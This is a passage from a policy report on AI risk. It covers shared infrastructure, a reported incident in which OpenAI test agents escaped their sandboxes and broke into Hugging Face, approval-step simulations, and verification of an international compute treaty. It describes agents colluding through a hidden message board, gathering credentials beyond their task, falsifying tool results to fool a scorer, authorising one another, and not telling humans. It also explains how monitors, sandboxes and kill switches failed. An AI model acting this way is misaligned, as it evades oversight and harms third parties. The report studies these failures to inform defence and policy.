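Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about the company's influence over its models. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that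 the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Both rulings can stand because the cases involve different laws.

The government's argument has some force. A developer can change a hosted model overnight, and even if the model runs on the military's own computers, the developer has shaped its behaviour in training and supplies the updates. But this is true of every AI developer, so it alone cannot explain why the government singled out Anthropic. The company was also unusually open about the limits it wanted. A buyer has a chance to go elsewhere if a supplier states its conditions during contract negotiations, but not if the supplier quietly builds them into the model. Punishing a supplier for stating its conditions could teach others to keep quiet about theirs.

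The military can reduce its dependence without a designation. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something similar to America's allies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the memorandum also requires any AI these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Buying from several companies helps if one of them withdraws its model, but the agencies still have to establish that each model does what they want.

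## What a misaligned AI system could gain from shared infrastructure

Buying from several suppliers is little protection if one of their models is misaligned. According to one argument, shared infrastructure could make such a failure much worse. Many different goals are easier to reach with more computing power, money, login credentials and running time, and hubs hold these resources for many customers at once. A system that gains unauthorised access to a hub would therefore get more from it than from access elsewhere.

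*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains the best-known version of the first step. A system told to design a drug and a system told to win at chess would both do better with more computers, and neither can finish if someone switches it off. Both could therefore have a reason to seek access their developers never meant them to have, even if neither is hostile. Whether real systems act on such reasons depends on how developers trained them and what the systems can access.

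How much an intruder can expect to gain from attacking a hub depends on the hub's size and on how well it separates its customers. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of getting into a small company that stores one set of credentials, and a 0.5% chance of getting into a hub that stores 1,000. The expected yield is 0.1 sets from the small company and 5 from the hub, even though the hub is 20 times harder to enter. But if the hub keeps its customers strictly apart, so that a break-in exposes only one set, its expected yield falls to 0.005, a twentieth of the small company's.

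Discussions of the subject often run together four outcomes:

- A system gains resources if it obtains credentials, data or computing power that nobody gave it.
- It spreads if the system, or the fault behind its behaviour, reaches other machines or organisations.
- It causes disruption if services stop working, whether or not that was the aim.
- It acquires influence if people hand it work and stop checking the results.

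The three-step argument is mainly about gaining resources. A system seeking resources has little reason to cause disruption, since a hub that has stopped working is useless to anything that depends on it. A system can also gain influence without breaking in.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for much of the industry. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Tens of thousands of agents worked on the tasks, each in an isolated virtual computer called a sandbox.

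The agents were supposed to work alone, but their sandboxes could fetch software packages from one internal service, a JFrog product called Artifactory that OpenAI hosted itself. Agents began leaving notes for one another there, and the service became the hub of their communication. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Containment failed because the sandboxes relied on a shared service that had its own internet connection and undiscovered flaws.

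The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first note for other agents in the package service |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team notices both the notes and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
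| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity brings the service down, and OpenAI investigates and replaces it, which erases the messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its security tests, and agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
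| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and two days later it discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

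OpenAI missed at least three chances to act sooner. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because responders had already identified the message board, two weeks before the intrusion. The people who led the response to the July outage still did not understand what the board meant, and they repaired the service and let the tests resume.

OpenAI also ran these tests without chain-of-thought monitoring, one of its main safeguards, which it applies to many models. The monitors check the text in which a model reasons before acting. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

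After the discovery, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the package service from the affected research environment, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. It made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

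### What the agents were after

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks probably had no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires.

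The pattern suggests that the agents were trying to pass a test they could not pass honestly, and that they did not initially intend to target Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the 93% is better evidence of which agents came to the board than of what they sought there, because agents that solved their tasks left, while those that were stuck kept running and had time to find the others.

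To look more directly at motive, Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in how the automatic scorer worked, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on looking up answers as a motive.

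Either way, the attack was pointless. The agents had worked out how to generate correct answers within hours of setting up the board. They continued because they believed the scorer would check their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

The 66 agents are the best evidence for the argument's first step, that gathering resources is useful for many goals. OpenAI similarly describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. No one had trained a model to seek power, although the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate.

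The evidence on continued operation is more mixed. Some agents agreed to risk or end their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Many believed their own score was already lost. They treated staying in operation as a means, and gave it up when it no longer served the goal. This behavior fits Bostrom's reasoning but does not support the stronger claim that any capable system will resist being switched off.

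### Misaligned models or careless people?

OpenAI calls the models' behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". In its view, agents without proper safeguards can now get round technical controls, cooperate through forbidden channels and "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

Woodward and Rogoyski blame people at OpenAI for the failure and reject the idea of a rogue model. They argue that the models did what they had been told to do, which was to find complex paths through a computer system, and that nobody had reliably enforced any boundaries. On this reading, such a system has no representation of what its operator intends and will take any route that reaches the objective.

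The record supports what they say about the safeguards. OpenAI ran the original tests without the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. When it later repeated this kind of test with both, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

However, the agents' transcripts suggest that the models did have some representation of their operator's intent. Each agent's instructions limited it to one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often stated that Hugging Face was out of bounds and then carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% took part. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a data set. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

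Wijk and colleagues also looked for deception and found that the agents worked hard to fool the automatic scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain tool results that agents had deliberately falsified, all in small and obvious tests. The researchers found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive people.

Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training, so the findings cannot show how much OpenAI's controls were at fault. OpenAI found in its own investigation that training had sometimes rewarded agents for this kind of probing.

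The two readings are compatible. People at OpenAI were responsible for the incident, and the models were misaligned in the means they used. Both containment and training therefore need to improve. If OpenAI improved only containment, its models would still be ready to exploit the next gap, and it cannot yet guarantee good behaviour through training alone.

OpenAI delayed its next model, and Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. Both make it hard to believe that OpenAI was seeking publicity, which Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect is sometimes the purpose of AI companies' alarming announcements.

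### Spies, testers and other accidents

The Chinese espionage campaign described earlier, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, involved similar abilities under human direction. The operators misled Anthropic's model about the purpose of the work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and delegated an estimated 80–90% of the tactical steps to it. People stepped in only at a few decision points. Few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings, so the operators had to check them.

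People chose the campaign's purpose, so it is evidence of what models can do, not of what they do unprompted. The remedies also differ. Anthropic could shut out the spies because they were customers with accounts, but in July OpenAI was running the model itself, so only its own staff could have blocked the model's access to the machines.

On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. In *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, Paganini (2026) says that the outside testing firm Irregular had mistakenly given the model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in a third-party service. The case is thinly documented, and the damage is hard to judge because the victim has not been identified.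 A week earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had compromised three organisations, also after a configuration error.

The two cases show that OpenAI's models were not unique in attacking real systems once they could reach them. They don't show that a model can break out of a sandbox, because the testers had left a way out. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, in another test run by Irregular. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison quotes a report that Irregular was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Willison, 2026). A testing firm that works for most of the leading developers is itself a hub, and a mistake in how it sets up its tests can recur at all of them.

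A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned that these gaps could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems. It called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents. The duty to disclose seems the easiest to justify, since Google's incidents took place in May but became public only months later.

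### Noise and concentrated defenders

None of these incidents took down a bank, a cloud provider or a power grid. Large-scale exploitation may be difficult, partly because AI attackers have so far been conspicuous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. The July agents were noisy enough that their traffic crashed the package service, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

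But noise helps only if someone understands it and acts. OpenAI took 15 days after the outage to find out what its agents were doing. The British finding may also soon be out of date. In March, no public model could complete the centre's simulated attack on a company network. By July, the strongest closed models were completing a 32-step attack on a simulated network in six or seven attempts out of ten. That network was weakly defended, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, but models are clearly getting better at these attacks.

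Hubs also concentrate defenders. A large provider can afford specialists that its customers cannot, and when it fixes a flaw or cancels stolen credentials, it protects all of them at once. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before it knew where the attack came from. On the cloud platform Modal, agents took over one customer's application and used it as a base for the attack, but OpenAI quotes Modal's statement that its platform and the isolation between customers held. At OpenAI, by contrast, many research jobs had shared a single credential for the package service. The agents gained far more from a foothold in a hub when its customers were poorly separated.

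Hugging Face succeeded in locking out the remaining agents on 13 July, but activity had already fallen sharply by then. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Hugging Face's defences therefore did not face the full group for long.

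Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that Hugging Face's defenders first turned to a leading American model for help, but its restrictions on hacking got in the way. They used an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead. Countries that depend on others for frontier models worry about losing access during an attack, and here an American company had a similar problem with no government involved.

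### Do approval steps slow capable systems?

Banks, cloud providers and utilities often require someone to approve an important action before it takes effect. A simulation published in November 2026 suggests that such approval steps slow the most capable agents the most. The simulation, in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), models an agent that improves its abilities by testing one idea after another. Some ideas become available only after earlier discoveries, and many lead nowhere.

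Intelligence in this model means skill at choosing what to test. With probability β the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the available ideas is productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is

π = β + (1 − β) × r.

If r = 5%, an agent with β = 0.9, which Luuk treats as superintelligent, chooses well 90.5% of the time, while an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 does so 14.5% of the time. Intelligence improves the choice of test but does not make any test quicker, so the first agent is about 6 times as fast. This advantage cannot exceed 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, however rare productive ideas become.

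Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence and measured how long agents took to make every discovery open to them. A test took one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. Two scenarios added a slow approval step to 10 of the 100 possible discoveries. The table shows how much faster the superintelligent agent was than an agent that chose almost at random.

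| Setting | Without approval steps | With approval steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 77.2 times | 18.0 times |
| Physical | 82.4 times | 42.8 times |

The digital advantage over the ordinary agent fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, mostly because the same delay adds proportionally more to a faster agent's time. If a fast agent needs 1 hour and a slow one 77.2, an approval delay of 3.5 hours for each raises their times to 4.5 and 80.7 hours. The slow agent takes only slightly longer, while the fast one takes more than four times as long, and its advantage falls from 77-fold to 18-fold.

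The result is sound, but only under two assumptions that matter a great deal here. The model's approval steps can only delay an action, which understates their value because a real reviewer can also refuse it. More importantly, the agent in the model cannot bypass these steps. Luuk accepts that a capable system might exploit flaws in existing infrastructure but treats this as separate from intelligence, even though such exploitation was central to what happened in July.

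According to OpenAI's account, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. An approval step is not a safeguard if the system it is meant to control can issue the approval itself or will accept it from anyone.

Luuk also finds that the protection is weaker in purely digital settings. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario, but only 9.4 in the digital one. A system trying to build a rival to TSMC would face years of physical work. Cloud accounts and payment messages involve no such wait, so at these hubs any delay has to come from the approval step. Luuk therefore recommends adding physical steps to important processes and setting tighter limits on what agents may do and know.

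### Spread and delegated work in critical infrastructure

Operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals are starting to use frontier models, which creates risks even without a break-in. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examines how an AI failure in one such system could spread to others.

In a traditional cascade, failures spread through physical links, as when one overloaded power line shifts its load to the next. Thapa and colleagues point out that AI adds links that are not physical. Two utilities with no physical connection may use the same model and share its flaws, rely on the same source of data, or let automated tools act on each other's output before anyone has checked it.

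The paper's main example is a grid operator that uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. The assistant takes in false information and recommends an unsafe action that looks reasonable, and a tired, rushed engineer accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same false information and slow the recovery. Google's cloud failure in 2025 had a similar knock-on effect on Cloudflare's customers, but they could see that something had stopped working, whereas an assistant that gives bad advice still appears to work.

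The review usefully describes how harm could spread, but it is weak evidence about misaligned systems. It is a qualitative synthesis and does not estimate how likely such harm is. The adversaries it covers are people, such as criminals, insiders and state-sponsored groups, and it mentions misaligned objectives only as one of several ways operators could lose control.

Personal AI agents could provide another route. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, compares the package service at OpenAI with the email and shared documents through which people's agents will increasingly meet. He argues that the combination has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The July agents spread a plan in much this way, because each one that read the board could take up the attack and pass it on. The comparison is limited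 because those agents were nearly all copies of one model with the same kind of task, while personal agents will have different models, owners and instructions.

Influence through delegation is the hardest of the four outcomes to detect, because the system has permission for everything it does. The investigation of the July incident is an example. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. It produced well over a thousand pages. They caught several errors, noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Although they were experts looking for this problem, they still had to rely heavily on its work. A grid engineer on a night shift is less able than they were to question an assistant's work.

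Thapa and colleagues recommend deploying AI in critical infrastructure with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval for important actions and a way to reverse mistakes. Human approval is the least reliable of these, because the engineer in their example approved the action. Narrow permissions work even when nobody is paying attention, and they limit what a misaligned system could gain, whether it broke in or an operator gave it access.

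Infrastructure operators are also less free to stop than OpenAI was, because OpenAI could halt its tests without cutting off anyone's electricity or water. A utility can switch off a suspect assistant only if staff can maintain the electricity or water supply without the assistant, so the utility needs manual procedures that staff practise regularly.

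## Halting or limiting AI development through monitored data centres

Stopping every developer in the world from building a more dangerous model is much harder than switching off one suspect assistant, because governments would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. No government can do that today. The most detailed plan for such a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers think that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to more capable general-purpose models, potentially for decades. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what would make the main parts of this regime unworkable.

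### The parts of the regime

Suppose an American company owns 50,000 H100s when the treaty takes effect. It may no longer use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. It needs approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones. It may modify older models using at most 10²³ operations. At the sustained speed assumed earlier for an H100, its chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 14 hours, so other countries would want to verify that the company was complying.

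Within 120 days, the government has to make sure that the company's chips, and every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, are in a declared facility. The company keeps ownership of its chips. The government gives an international technical body a register of the chips, updates it at least every 90 days and announces any transfer two weeks ahead. Even broken chips stay on the register until the body certifies their destruction.

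Under the treaty, inspectors would follow new chips from the memory and logic factories to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This monitoring should be one of the easier parts of the treaty, since so few factories make AI chips. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would let developers get more out of the computing power they still have. The restrictions cover more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical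 staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

Finally, a member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another country. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves the request, the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Approval requires consensus on the council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious gap in the draft. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. The treaty would be stronger with that rule, although a veto would look suspicious and both powers would keep using their intelligence agencies.

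### What inspectors would need to see

For a training run that needs approval, the developer would hand over its training code, its training data and an estimate of the operations required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only approved techniques, but could not take storage devices away. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training or order a pause.

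Most of the remaining chips would be running existing models, and inspectors would need to check that nobody was secretly using them for training. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model), so slower cables can prevent training while still allowing inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also describes rerunning part of the declared work, much as in proof of training. If no method gives enough assurance, the chips have to stay off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training above a threshold, partly through limits built into the chips. Such chips are years away, so Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first.

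No existing rule provides anything like this. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari points out that it relies on figures the developers report themselves.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They must confirm that a country's declared computing matches its description and follows the rules, and that the country has no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. A country that cheats carefully will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden sites, it will build a hidden site, and the system will be only 20% effective. Two further methods, each with an independent 50% chance of exposing the site, would raise this to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 80%.

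Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover the whole task.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A log of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing | Inspectors have to trust the chip's supplier |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data exchanged matches the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
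| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips, with unsolved problems | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Nearly ready | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Nearly ready | People may lie successfully |
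| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | In use for other purposes | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks loyal staff and punishes informers. The first three could give firmer evidence, though Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to evade them until engineers make substantial progress.

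The two plans also treat secrets differently. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors review code and data under supervision. Baker and colleagues would run the tests on computers that both sides had secured and that could release only a small result, such as a pass or a fail. If the second arrangement can be built, rivals are more likely to accept it.

### Why training is easier to restrain than use

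According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, but a few can run it afterwards. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100s draw 140 megawatts, while eight draw about 11 kilowatts. The parameters of the leading open-weight models Barnett cites take up around 1 terabyte, so they can be copied onto a portable drive.

Even a developer that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival, because developers train a model on many machines at once and save copies along the way. Inspectors would therefore also have to monitor inference, including on small clusters. The treaty exempts clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a 1-terabyte model. Kimi K3, the 2,800-gigabyte model described earlier, would not fit, but smaller models keep getting better.

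Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model, including one that could substantially help develop a directly harmful model. Some models may already be close. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that increasingly help to build their successors. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Letting people keep using every existing model was a sensible concession when Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty in 2025, but a treaty signed now would probably need to monitor the use of the strongest models from its first day.

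Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI development and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. Three of the five are developing a dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing a model that can keep itself running without human help. The other two are efficiency gains and entirely new methods of building AI, either of which could make a limit on training compute useless.

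### How a compute threshold wears away

If a capability needs C₀ operations today, and better methods divide that requirement by g every year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

Barnett cites estimates of g that range from 3 to 60. The highest is Scher's figure for how quickly developers can match what another model can already do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, puts the gain at about 6. The table starts from a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today. Its last column uses the draft treaty's assumption that 16 H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster, can perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days.

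| Yearly gain (g) | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ is enough | Training time on 16 H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years | 22 years |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years | 5.6 years |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years | 20 days |

At the low estimate of g, governments have several years before the ceiling fails. At the high estimate, a hidden room of computers could do what the ceiling is meant to prevent within two years. Setting the ceiling ten times lower would add 2.1 years if g is 3, but less than seven months if g is 60. Slowing research has a much larger effect. If restrictions cut g to 1.2, the 10²⁴ ceiling would last 25 years. The restrictions on research therefore have the most influence on how long the treaty works, but they are also the part scientists would resent most.

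The formula assumes steady progress, which makes the regime look more effective than it may be. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery like that could come with little warning.

The problem looked more urgent after 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute, and added that the figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user replied that "most"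 leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.

The reply is correct, but the disclosure still leaves less room for error. A reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, like the one in President Biden's revoked order, would have missed most of these models. The treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have stopped any that used at least that much. Baker and colleagues' plan covers only training runs that use thousands of chips for several months. At the low end, 2,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year (g = 6), a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fall below that level in about a year and a half.

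Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They want to use verification to monitor the most capable models, so that defenders can understand and use new capabilities before they spread. Scher and colleagues want to keep limits in place until researchers can reliably align a superintelligence. Their plan works only if governments can suppress progress in methods for as long as that takes, which is a much stronger assumption than Baker and colleagues make.

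Developers are also discussing limits that do not count operations. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. More efficient methods would not weaken such a limit, because it measures the result of training rather than the computation used. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, and inspectors could not calculate it from a site's chips or electricity use.

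Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of computing that companies spend on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They think that simple logs would be too easy to manipulate but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that is 6% of a company's total computing, a company with a million H100s could misreport 60,000 of them, twice as many as it takes to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The method could verify a slowdown but would be weak evidence of a complete halt.

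### Hidden and scattered chips

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily, and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100 chips use only about as much power as 19 American homes.

Smuggling makes this worse. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. At the speed assumed above for the American company, a training run on 1,000 H100s would reach the treaty's ceiling in about a month. Inspectors who found 99% of the smuggled chips would therefore still miss enough for several forbidden training runs. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that many governments would not want rivals to inspect their military data centres.

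Distributed training would let developers do without large sites. The developer divides the work among many small clusters, which train separately for a while and then exchange updates over the internet. One 16-chip cluster needs two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Eight could do it in three months if they lost no time coordinating, and each would look legal. In practice, coordination would slow them down, and every cluster needs enough memory for its part of the work. But the methods are improving. Barnett cites a 2026 project in which participants who did not have to trust one another trained a model over the internet. The model had 72 billion parameters, about a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3.

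Barnett considers several replies:

- Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, so that each could handle only small models.
- They could lower the permitted size below 16 H100s, which would bring in many more owners and make inspections more intrusive.
- Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent developer might disguise them.
- Intelligence agencies could search for the organisers.

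The memory cap seems the best place to start, because it burdens few ordinary users and makes training large models more awkward. The cap would fail if dangerous models became small. Restricting research on distributed training, as the treaty does, would gain time, but AI companies and smaller groups have already published much of that research.

### Stopping AI in an emergency

A model that escapes control may have to be stopped within minutes, whereas a treaty takes years to negotiate. Developers have the most direct means of stopping such a model. Alex Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported OpenAI's first pause in August, after the Hugging Face incident. On 20 September another internal model reached the internet from a restricted training environment, and the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*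 (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes its safeguards since then.

OpenAI has also built a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself goes down. This default addresses September's failure well, because a fault now stops the models instead of leaving them running. But the 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to act, and in July OpenAI took far longer than that to notice what its agents were doing. The system also covers only OpenAI's research computers, so it could not stop a copy of a model running elsewhere.

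Stopping such a copy could require extreme measures. Barnett describes a 2025 RAND study by Michael Vermeer, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which explores shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. An internet shutdown would cut off most of the hubs described in this report, including cloud services and bank messaging. A pulse could damage the power grid that hospitals and water systems depend on. Even these measures might fail, since some data centres have shielding against such pulses. A government would have to be very sure of the danger before it harmed its own population this badly, and by then it might be too late. This is a strong practical reason to contain models while they are still in a known building that somebody can switch off.

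### Deterrence by threatening data centres

States could also try to restrain one another without inspections, signed agreements or mutual trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate, as a last resort, to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

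An important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards a dangerous model is gradual and mostly hidden. Even developers cannot confidently predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. A rival watching from abroad could easily attack an ordinary data centre by mistake, or wait until the model had been finished and copied, when destroying the data centre would achieve little.

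Threats of attack also encourage states to hide and protect their data centres, but inspectors need the sites to be few and visible. An attack on a data centre used for both AI training and other services could disrupt banks and hospitals. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

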